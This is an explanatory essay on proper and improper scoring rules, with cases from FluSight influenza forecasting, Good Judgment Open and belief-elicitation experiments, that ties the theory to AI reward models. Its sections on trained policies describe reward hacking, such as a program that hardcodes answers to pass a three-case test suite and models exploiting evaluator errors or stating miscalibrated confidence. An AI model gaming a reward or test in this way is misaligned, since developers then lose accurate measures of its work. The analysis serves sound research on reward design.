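# Scoring Signals That Reward Misreporting, and What They Predict for AI Reward Signals

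## Scoring rules, reward models and what gaming a score means

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability into a payment once it is known whether the event happened. Suppose a weather forecaster tells her employer on Monday that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain on Tuesday. On Wednesday the employer pays her the amount the rule sets for a forecast of 0.7 followed by rain, or for a forecast of 0.7 followed by a dry day. Some formulas pay her best for stating the probability she believes, but under others she does better by stating a different one, so an employer who picks one of those is paying for bad forecasts. Developers who train AI systems with rewards face a related problem, since a reward is also a formula applied to an output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not the developer wanted them.

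In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their verification score than to predict the weather, and so may end up "playing the system". The computer scientist John McCarthy treated the same problem as a matter of contracts. In a letter recalling a 1956 paper of his, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The client first needs a payoff rule under which the weatherman will give the probabilities he believes.

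Some vocabulary makes this precise. The forecaster's *report*, r, is what she submits for scoring. Her *belief*, p, is the probability that she herself assigns to rain. The *outcome* is the fact that the employer observes afterwards, 1 for rain and 0 for dry. If S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) stand for what the report r earns in each case, her *expected score* is

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The report determines the score for each of the two outcomes, and the belief determines how those scores are weighted in the expected score. A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the belief, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, r = p. It is *strictly proper* if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. A rule is *weakly proper* if it is proper but some dishonest report ties with the honest one, and *improper* if, for some belief, a dishonest report has a higher expected score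 than the honest one. "Dishonest" here means only that r differs from p; it implies no wish to deceive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review, defines proper and strictly proper rules for forecasts of any quantity, not just yes-or-no events.

These definitions assume a forecaster who wants only to maximize her expected score. Real people dislike risk, but Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, point out that the employer can correct for this if the forecaster values money according to a known, invertible utility function. Applying the inverse of that function to the score before paying her restores the incentive for honesty. It is much harder to ensure that she wants nothing besides the score.

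### The Brier score and the log score

The two most familiar strictly proper rules are both short. The *Brier score*, written as a reward so that higher is better, is

S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = −r².

Substituting these into the expected score and rearranging gives −p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The report r appears only in the second term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so only an honest report maximizes the expected score. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, state the same result in terms of penalties, where a misreport increases the expected penalty by the squared distance between report and belief. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 if she reports 0.7, −0.25 if she reports 0.9 and −0.30 if she reports 1.

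Brier summed the penalty over both categories, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. The formula above is half of that with the sign reversed. This rescaling is harmless because multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the best report. Brier illustrated the penalty with ten actual forecasts, which averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have averaged 0.42.

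The *log score* pays the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened:

S(r, 1) = ln r and S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r).

Under the log score, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 has an expected score of about −0.61 if she reports 0.7 and about −0.76 if she reports 0.9. If she reports 1, her expected score is minus infinity, because she believes there is a 30 per cent chance of an outcome she has called impossible. An honest report is best under both the Brier and log scores, but the penalties for other reports can differ greatly. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.01 and reports 0.02 loses 0.0001 in expectation under the Brier score and about 0.003 under the log score.

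### The convexity theorem

One construction produces both rules and every other strictly proper scoring rule. It uses the *honest-score curve* T(p), which is the expected score of an agent who believes the probability of rain is p and reports p. For the Brier score, T(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 to −0.25 at p = 0.5. If the report is fixed at 0.7 while the belief varies, the expected score is a straight line in p, rising from −0.49 when rain is impossible to −0.09 when it is certain.

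| Belief p | Honest report, T(p) | Report of 0.7 | Loss from reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.04 |

The line is tangent to the curve at 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else. Each report has its own tangent, and the curve is the upper edge of all these tangents.

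By the theorem, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its honest-score curve is strictly convex (it bends upward throughout, with no straight stretch) and the line for each report is tangent to the curve at that report. If the curve is convex but has straight stretches, the rule is only weakly proper. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there and stays below it elsewhere can serve as the tangent. Gneiting and Raftery add the technical condition that scores must be finite, except that a report may score minus infinity when an event it gave zero probability occurs, as happens with the log score.

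With two outcomes, the proof starts from a proper rule. Honesty is always among the best reports under such a rule, so T equals the highest line at each belief. The maximum of straight lines is convex, so T is convex. Frongillo and Kash (2012) stress in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that this is why convexity keeps appearing in problems about truthful reporting, in auctions as well as in forecasting. If the curve had a straight stretch, the line for a report inside that stretch would run along it, and an agent with a neighbouring belief could submit that report without lowering its expected score. A strictly proper rule doesn't allow this, so its curve has no straight stretch.

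For the other direction, start with any strictly convex curve T, draw the tangent at r, and read off its heights at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = T(r) + (1 − r) · T′(r) and S(r, 0) = T(r) − r · T′(r),

where T′(r) is the slope at r. Pay those amounts. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it except at the point of contact, so every misreport loses exactly the gap between curve and tangent. With T(p) = −p(1 − p) the two formulas return the Brier score.

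A convex honest-score curve does not make a scoring rule proper unless the rule's lines are also tangent to the curve. The *linear score*, for example, is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its honest-score curve, p² + (1 − p)², is strictly convex, but its lines cross the curve instead of being tangent to it, so the rule is improper.

The result took half a century to reach its present form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it from McCarthy's 1956 version for finitely many outcomes, through Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 extension, to Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem. The formula is usually called the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 treatment of subjective probability. According to the economist Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, McCarthy stated the theorem without proof. McCarthy's letter also mentions an error that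 Gleason had found in the case of two possible weather outcomes and that McCarthy never got around to understanding.

The theorem lets someone choosing a rule use any strictly convex curve, and the curvature at each belief determines how much a small misreport lowers the expected score. The Brier curve has the same curvature everywhere. The log curve bends more sharply towards 0 and 1, so it suits cases where the difference between a one per cent risk and a two per cent risk matters.

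### Lies that pay and lies that cost nothing

A scoring scheme can fail to secure honesty in two ways that need different remedies, but people often describe both as "rewarding lying".

Under an improper scoring rule, a forecaster with certain beliefs expects to earn more by misreporting them. Her best misreport follows from the formula, so an auditor can calculate it before anyone submits a report. Under a weakly proper rule, honesty is always a best report, but a misreport may earn just as much. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the simplest example, a contract that pays the expert $5 whatever she reports.

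Less obvious ties arise when a rule uses only part of the report. The *zero-one score* pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Its honest-score curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, which gives two straight segments that meet in a corner at one half. All reports above one half share a single line, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 can report 0.99 with no loss. Fang and colleagues give similar examples for forecasts of a number, where the rule uses only the forecast's mean or median, so any distribution with the right mean or median earns the full score.

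Suppose a language model answers a question and states its confidence, c, that the answer is correct. The confidence is a report, and the correctness of the answer is the outcome. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines strict and weak versions of the conditions that a reward for calibrated confidence should meet. The common reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one meets only the weak version, because c has no effect on the reward. Adding a Brier term, so that a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², makes the reward meet the strict version. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) analyses this combination.

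A tie matters because most reports have more than one use. Suppose a forecaster also gains a small benefit, worth 0.02 on the scale of her score, whenever she reports at least 0.8, perhaps because a manager then approves a project. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses only 0.01 by reporting 0.8, so she exaggerates. One who believes 0.6 would lose 0.04, so she reports honestly. Under the zero-one score, everyone with a belief above one half would report at least 0.8, even if the benefit were a thousand times smaller.

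Side benefits can thus still lead a forecaster to misreport under a strictly proper rule, but misreporting lowers the expected score, which limits how far the report moves from the forecaster's actual belief. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent whose report earns a strictly proper score and also decides whether someone approves an action, and find the resulting distortion predictable. A weakly proper rule doesn't allow such a prediction, because it doesn't determine which of the reports tied for the best expected score the forecaster will give. An auditor has to look for whatever else depends on the report. An improper rule needs a new formula even if the forecaster has no other interests.

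### What is wrong with a deterministic rule

A scoring rule can be fixed and public and still reward honest reporting, so it doesn't need randomness or secrecy to prevent gaming. The Brier score, for example, always gives the same score for the same report and outcome, yet a forecaster who studied it for years would find no better strategy than reporting honestly. Determinism does cause problems elsewhere in the process, and the word covers three different arrangements.

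**A fixed rule picks winners from scores.** A contest organiser may add up strictly proper scores and give the whole prize to the highest total. Each entrant then tries to maximise her chance of finishing first rather than her expected score, and an overconfident report may raise that chance even though it lowers her expected score. The organiser has in effect replaced the original scoring rule with a new one, which must be tested separately to see whether it is strictly proper.

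**Reports determine actions through a fixed rule.** Chen and colleagues describe a company that asks an expert how likely solar and wind investments are to turn a profit, then invests in whichever looks better. The company only learns how the chosen investment turned out, so it can only score the forecast for that investment. An expert who expects to earn more on the solar forecast has a reason to understate wind's chances, because if the company chooses solar, it can't check the wind forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that strict properness in this setting requires the company to choose at random, with some chance of taking each action, including the ones that look bad.

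**The score is a fixed function of the output and does not depend on the outcome.** A teacher uses such a score when marking essays on how convincing they sound, without checking the facts. In the picture of lines and curves, each report earns the same score whether or not the event happens, so every line is horizontal. The highest line is therefore highest at every belief, so such a score cannot be strictly proper. Language models used to judge text are an example. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) acknowledges that their scores often agree closely with human judgements of quality, but they do not guarantee truthfulness and are open to strategic manipulation.

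Randomness in the company's choice between solar and wind helps because it lets the company observe outcomes it would otherwise never see. Adding noise to the teacher's marks would not reveal any such outcomes.

### From forecasters to trained policies

A language model may produce different texts from the same prompt, so the model under training can be treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt, called the *policy*. In *reinforcement learning*, a program samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make outputs that scored better than usual more probable. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well.

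The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers have trained on human or AI judgements, such as which of two answers is better. It gives a number to each pair of prompt and output. Where a task allows an automatic check, developers can instead use a *verifier*, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for computer code, which accepts or rejects the output. Verifiers can also make mistakes. If a test suite checks a sorting program on only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those lists and prints the matching one will pass, although it cannot sort anything else. That program is an *accepted error*, an output that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. *Reward hacking* is the broader pattern in which the measured reward rises while what it was meant to measure falls.

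The term "report" applies easily here, to a stated confidence, an answer or a whole text, but "belief" is harder to apply because nobody can simply ask a policy for its private probability. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training capable systems to answer questions honestly, a training objective that depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot directly reward the answers the agent believes. Developers can try to reward true answers instead. In the paper's example, a referee is rewarded for true calls, and the best policy is always to follow the linesmen. The referee's calls are then honest even when the linesmen are wrong.

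Much of the theory still applies if "belief" means the probability that the policy's information supports. Suppose a model answers seventy out of a hundred questions correctly and cannot tell which are harder. If it states a confidence of 0.7 on all of them, its average Brier score is −0.21; if it states 0.9, the average is −0.25. These are the same figures as for the forecaster earlier, with a frequency in place of a belief, and the arithmetic does not require the model to hold an opinion or to plan. Training on this reward favours 0.7, and training on an improper reward would favour a wrong number by the same mechanism. Under a weakly proper reward the averages tie, so the reward does not favour either number, and the stated confidence will stay where earlier training left it or drift as the model changes in other ways.

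The analogy between forecasters and policies is limited because they find high-scoring outputs differently. A forecaster can read the contract, work out the best report and submit it on her first try, even if she has never said anything like it before. A policy's outputs become more probable only when training samples them or something related to them, so a flaw that a human would exploit at once may go unexploited for a long time. Strict properness determines which output has the highest expected reward, but not whether a given training algorithm will find it.

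In another respect, people are safer than policies trained by reinforcement learning. McCarthy remarked in the 1981 letter that society may work better than incentive theory would predict, because people want to do what others expect of them regardless of the reward. A forecaster who notices a loophole may decide not to exploit it. Reinforcement learning includes no such decision unless earlier training has given the policy a similar disposition. Even then, if the policy samples an exploit that earns a high reward, training makes that exploit more likely.

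*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* warns that an agent which learns to model the mechanism behind an evaluator's mistakes may have an incentive to exploit them through dishonesty. That is gaming in the forecaster's sense, and sufficiently capable systems may well do it. But a policy can also arrive at the fake sorting program without any model of the test suite. If it produces the program once by chance and the verifier accepts it, training makes it more likely to produce that program again. A programmer who knew the three test lists and submitted the same code would be cheating, but the test results would be the same in both cases.

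## How to test whether a score pays for an honest report

An auditor needs only a scoring rule's formula to test whether it rewards honesty. The test has five steps.

1. Write the score as a function S(r, x) of the report r and the outcome x. Put in everything that changes the final number, including caps, bonuses, weights and whatever an agent receives for giving no answer.
2. Choose a belief p and work out the expected score of every possible report, p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).
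3. Find the report with the highest expected score, and note any ties.
4. Compare that report with p. If it beats p, the rule is improper. If it only ties with p, the rule is at best weakly proper.
5. Record the gain from the best lie, which is the highest expected score minus the expected score of the honest report.

The next step is to repeat the calculation for other beliefs. A rule is improper if a false report earns a higher expected score at even one belief, so passing at several beliefs doesn't show that the rule is proper. For yes-or-no events, a spreadsheet that tries every combination of p and r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 will catch most failures. The size of the gain matters as much as whether the rule is improper, because "improper" covers both rules that barely fail and rules that reward extreme exaggeration.

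### Two scores at a belief of 0.7

The linear score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If she reports a probability r for an event, her score is S(r, 1) = r if it happens and S(r, 0) = 1 − r if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4r. This increases with r, so her best report is 1. That report has an expected score of 0.70, which is 0.12 more than the 0.58 she would expect from honestly reporting 0.7.

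The other score is 1 minus the squared error, which is the Brier score with a constant added to keep it positive, so S(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = 1 − r². An honest report of 0.7 now scores 0.79 on average, while a report of 1 averages 0.70, because it scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Linear score | 1 minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
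| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An auditor who tried only a belief of 0.5 would have found no gain from lying under the linear score, because every report has an expected score of 0.5 at that belief. For beliefs above 0.5, the expected gain from the best lie is (1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the belief. This gain peaks at 0.125 when the belief is 0.75 and falls to zero as the belief approaches 1.

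The right-hand column falls by equal amounts on either side of 0.7 because the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², the earlier Brier formula with its sign reversed. The first term doesn't depend on the report, so a misreport lowers the expected score by exactly the second. A forecaster who moves her report 0.1 away from her honest probability in either direction therefore lowers her expected score by 0.01, whether that probability is 0.2 or 0.7.

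### FluSight and the multibin score

Serious forecasting programmes have used improper scoring rules for years at a time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting competition called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. Teams submitted weekly probabilities for quantities such as the week in which the season would peak, or the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead. The CDC scored each forecast by the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the observed value and its near neighbours. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes a round in which, if the season peaked in week 10, a forecast scored the logarithm of its total probability for weeks 9, 10 and 11. For the illness share, which was divided into bins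 0.1 percentage points wide, the organisers later counted five bins on either side of the observed one.

The tolerance in this *multibin log score* was sensible because health officials care little whether a forecast misses the peak by a week, and it also made the results less sensitive to later corrections in the data. But Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that it can give forecasters an incentive to misreport. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If she reports this, she scores ln(2/3) when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and ln(1) = 0 when it comes in week 4, an average of −0.270. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 in all three cases because each week lies inside the tolerance, so the false report never scores worse than the honest one.

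When a forecaster's belief is lopsided, the report with the highest expected score can give no probability to the week she thinks most likely. In Bracher's example, a forecaster gives week 2 a 60 per cent chance and spreads the rest over weeks 3 to 6. Her best report puts about 91 per cent on week 3, about 9 per cent on week 5 and nothing on week 2, which raises her expected score from −0.417 to −0.256.

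Scoring with a tolerance amounts to blurring the forecast, by replacing each week's probability with the average over that week and its neighbours, and then applying the ordinary log score. Since the log score is strictly proper, the forecaster does best when the blurred forecast matches her belief as closely as possible. She therefore submits a forecast sharper than her belief, so that the blurring brings it back.

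To measure the gain on real forecasts, Bracher took the national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17 and replaced each with its best misreport. The average score against the actual outcomes improved on all seven targets, by between 0.03 for the height of the peak and 0.11 for the illness share one week ahead. The latter rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the accepted range from 74 to 83 per cent. The altered forecasts for the illness share were rows of spikes with gaps between them, of little use to a health department.

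Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But he pointed out that forecasters routinely tune their models to do well on the evaluation's measure, and that this could distort their forecasts without anyone noticing, much as training can distort a policy. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) did not tune this way. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, they said they chose the weights in their combined forecast with the ordinary log score because it is proper.

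Nicholas Reich and colleagues had used the multibin score to compare FluSight forecasts and had mentioned that it was improper. They replied to Bracher by discussing which scores are useful in public health. From the 2019–20 season, the competition counted only the observed bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's criticism and the response to it. Reich and Bracher then worked together on *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which acknowledges that practitioners found the multibin score easier to interpret and lists its improperness as the disadvantage.

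The replacement was not quite proper either. FluSight raised any score below −10 to −10 so that a single forecast of zero could not make a team's average minus infinity. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* includes this floor in the score used from 2019/20, and Bracher and colleagues note that the floor breaks properness. Step 5 of the test shows that the effect is small. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster gains by reporting 0 whenever she thinks the event is less likely than about 1 in 8,000, but she never gains more than 0.00005. Even if she does this in all 131 bins, she gains less than 0.01, compared with as much as 0.11 under the multibin score.

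The CDC has since changed its format, and teams now forecast hospital admissions as a set of ranges. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* relies mainly on the *weighted interval score*. For a single range, this score is a penalty equal to the width of the range, plus an added penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80 per cent range, the added penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. Narrowing the range reduces the width penalty but makes a miss more likely, and a forecaster minimizes her expected total penalty by reporting the range she believes. The score gives some credit for a near miss, as the multibin score was meant to do, and Bracher and colleagues confirm that the weighted interval score is proper.

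### Good Judgment Open and weights that depend on the outcome

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site whose best performers can become "Superforecasters". Its questions stay open for months, and forecasters can update their answers daily. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that the site's scoring rule was improper, although it was based on the Brier score. The site averaged each forecaster's daily penalty over the days the question was open. If a question planned for a year closed after two weeks because the event had happened, the average covered only those two weeks.

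Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks and cannot happen after that, while the question stays open for a year if it doesn't. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0 from then on. If the event happens, her early report makes up the whole of her score. If it doesn't, the early report covers 2 weeks out of 52. Her expected penalty is

0.1 · (1 − r)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · r²,

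which is smallest at r = 0.74. By reporting 74 per cent when she believes 10, she cuts her expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026.

The general pattern is worth knowing, because it turns up wherever someone adjusts a proper score after the fact. If a rule multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it doesn't, the best report is

p · w₁ / (p · w₁ + (1 − p) · w₀).

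For beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, the best report equals p only if the two weights are the same. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening in the first half of the question's period and cannot happen later. The weights are 1 and 1/2, and the best report is 75 per cent. If the event instead has a 1 per cent chance and can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the formula gives about 88 per cent (the paper prints 99.86 per cent, an arithmetical error). Relative scores also need this check, because dividing by a baseline model's penalty, as the CDC does, introduces a weight that depends on outcomes, though over a whole season one outcome barely changes the baseline's total.

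Sempere and Lawsen propose dividing by the question's planned length, even if it closes early. The early report then has a weight of 2/52 in both cases, so honesty is again the best strategy. The drawback is that questions that resolve early have little effect on a forecaster's overall score. Metaculus, a forecasting site that already scores this way, had to explain this to confused newcomers.

There is little evidence that forecasters responded to the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. They judged that the consensus started too high, as the rule would encourage. They do not think anyone did this deliberately, and a single question cannot separate the effect from ordinary overestimation. When they contacted the company behind the site, it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during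 a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, but the other participants had voted to keep the rule. The company's in-house platform for Superforecasters used a proper rule.

Step 1 of the test is to check what an agent receives for giving no answer, and Sempere and Lawsen show why that matters. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier penalty of 0.09 on a site that ranks people by their average. A question whose true probability is 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21 even if she knows that probability exactly, so she should expect answering it to worsen her average. To protect her ranking, she should skip every question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The answers she does give are honest, but they tell the site's users nothing about the uncertain questions, where they presumably need the most help. Requiring an answer to every question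 removes the problem, as does filling the gaps with the community's median forecast.

### Scores computed over many reports at once

If everyone has to answer every question, honest reporting remains the best strategy when a strictly proper score is added up or averaged, because each report affects only its own term. Measures of calibration work differently. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time, and so on for every other stated probability. Measuring this requires a set of forecasts, and each report helps determine which others it is grouped with.

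The best-known measure, *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the fraction of events that happened, and averages the gaps over all forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probabilities scores much worse than one who knows nothing about the individual events. The example has a large number of independent events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The uninformed forecaster says 0.5 every time, so all the forecasts fall into one group, about half of the events happen, and the error is close to zero. The truthful forecaster gives a different probability for each event, so every group contains a single event and the fraction that happened is either 0 or 1. The gap in every group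 is therefore at least 1/3, and so is the error.

With 10,000 events, the constant predictor's error averages about 0.004 and the truthful predictor's about 0.48. The Brier penalty ranks them correctly, since it is lower for the truthful predictor (0.241) than for the constant one (0.25).

In practice, analysts group similar forecasts together, such as all those between 0.4 and 0.5. This reduces the penalty for honesty, but a constant answer still has an advantage. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are. A developer who selected models by calibration error alone would favour models that always state the base rate.

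A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has further ways to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence made of blocks of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 1/2, 0 and 1. Over many blocks, the coin is unlikely to land heads exactly half the time, and the difference counts as calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 1/2 for the coin toss, but her next forecasts depend on the result. After heads, she says 1/2 for the event that never happens and is honest about the one that always happens. After tails, she is honest about the event that never happens and says 1/2 for the one that always happens. In every block, exactly half of the events to which she gave 1/2 happen, so her calibration is perfect even though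 she misreported an event whose outcome she knew in advance.

Haghtalab and colleagues call the difference between the honest forecaster's penalty and the strategic forecaster's a *truthfulness gap*, and calculate it for the main measures in use, with penalties totaled over T forecasts. Under expected calibration error, on some sequences the strategic forecaster has zero penalty while the honest one has a penalty proportional to T. Under several smoother measures, the honest forecaster's penalty grows with the square root of T and the strategic one's is again zero. Large gaps can also arise on ordinary sequences. Under one of these measures, *smooth calibration error*, the gap is large whenever the events are independent and none of them is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to.

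Proper scores have no truthfulness gap, but they cannot replace a measure of calibration. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 each time. An auditor can't tell from that number alone whether the forecaster is miscalibrated or the events are hard to predict.

Haghtalab and colleagues instead propose a measure based on smooth calibration error, which multiplies each forecast's error by a weight that changes only gradually with the stated probability, adds up the results, and takes the largest total that any such set of weights can produce. Their version computes this on a random subset that includes each forecast with probability one half, and averages over all possible subsets. The strategic forecaster in the coin example relied on cancelling one known deviation with another. A random subset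 may include the deviation but not its correction, so the strategy gains little. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one, however long the sequence. A forecaster may still be able to reduce the expected penalty by lying, but only within that limit.

Hartline and colleagues remove the remaining gain from misreporting when all forecasts are made before any outcome is known and the events are independent. Their measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, splits the forecasts into those below a threshold q and the rest. For each group, it sums forecast minus outcome over all the events and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all values of q between 0 and 1.

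The proof is a version of the Brier algebra above. For any group of independent events, the expected square of the total is

(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

Honest forecasts make the first part zero. The second part comes from chance alone, and its total over both groups is the same however the forecasts are divided between them, because the variances of independent events add up. A forecaster who misreports can move events from one group to another, but this can only increase the first part and doesn't change the second. Standard calibration errors divide each group's result by the size of the group, which makes the chance part smaller in large groups. This is why a forecaster can score better by giving every event the same number.

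In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the new measure gives the truthful predictor a slightly lower expected error (about 0.241/T) than the constant predictor (0.25/T). But a forecaster who knows the average probability in the particular set of events can report it for every event and tie exactly with the truthful predictor, since the first part is then zero as well. The measure is therefore only weakly proper for a fixed set of events, and anyone who wants informative forecasts also needs a score such as Brier's.

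Honest reports can score worse than dishonest ones when outcomes are not independent. Suppose two events are certain to turn out the same way, each with probability 1/2. Honest reports of 0.5 and 0.5 give an expected total of 1 before the division by T². Reports of 0.4 and 0.6 lower it to 0.904, because they sometimes land in different groups, where their errors are squared separately instead of being added first. Hartline and colleagues say it is an open question whether any sound calibration measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time and may depend on each other.

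### How steep the penalty is

Strict properness does not determine how much a lie lowers the expected score, and under the Brier score a small lie lowers it very little. The economists Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people tell the truth under such an incentive in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They used the *binarized scoring rule*, which many experimenters prefer because it works for people who dislike risk. The participant's score is her chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8. For a report r, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't, the same formula as in the table for a belief of 0.7. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly.

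Participants saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that the experimenters would select the red one. They then had to state how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Because participants had just learned the answer, Danz and colleagues could identify a false report without guessing at anyone's private belief. The groups differed only in what they learned about the payment. One group heard that honesty maximised their chance of winning and saw the exact odds for each possible report. Another group did not see the odds.

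Participants who were told the odds misreported more. In the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), error rates exceeded 40 per cent under full information, and only 15 per cent of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were skewed towards 50 per cent. Another group was not given the odds at the start but could work them out from feedback after each round. These participants made few false reports at first, but by the end they made as many as the fully informed group.

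The odds suggest why a participant might misreport. When the true probability of red is 0.8, an honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent. Losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks like a good trade until she weights each by how likely it is. With that weighting, the overall chance of winning is 84 per cent for an honest report, 83 per cent for a report of 0.7 and 80 per cent for a report of 0.6. On an $8 prize, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected payment by eight cents.

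Misunderstanding explains part of this. When Danz and colleagues gave participants a calculator that did the weighting for them, reports no longer leaned towards the centre, but false reports remained common. The researchers also offered people the same pairs of odds as a plain choice between lotteries, without asking about beliefs, and a large majority still failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

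Such errors can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the odds, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain the difference, as in the original study. The gap in confidence disappeared from the data when participants saw the odds. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data on the scoring rule and confirmed the lean towards the centre. This supports the statistics but adds no new experimental data. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a wider review, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers in practice.

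A policy under training doesn't read a table of odds, so we have no reason to expect it to lean towards the centre in this way. Instead, when the penalty for misreporting is shallow, noise can hide the advantage of an honest report. Suppose the supported probability is 0.7 and an algorithm, or an auditor, compares the Brier scores of two fixed reports, 0.7 and 0.8. The honest report is better by 0.01 on average, but on any single event it is either better by 0.15 or worse by 0.05. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent outcomes. For reports of 0.70 and 0.71, this takes about 34,000. Multiplying the score by a hundred doesn't reduce the number of outcomes needed, because the noise grows by the same factor.

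## Prizes and cut-offs that depend on a proper score

Misreporting a probability slightly worsens the expected Brier score so little that a modest side benefit can outweigh the loss. Contest organisers create such a benefit when they give a prize to whoever has the highest total score, and platforms with limited room create one when they accept only agents whose stated probability is high enough.

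### Winner-takes-all contests

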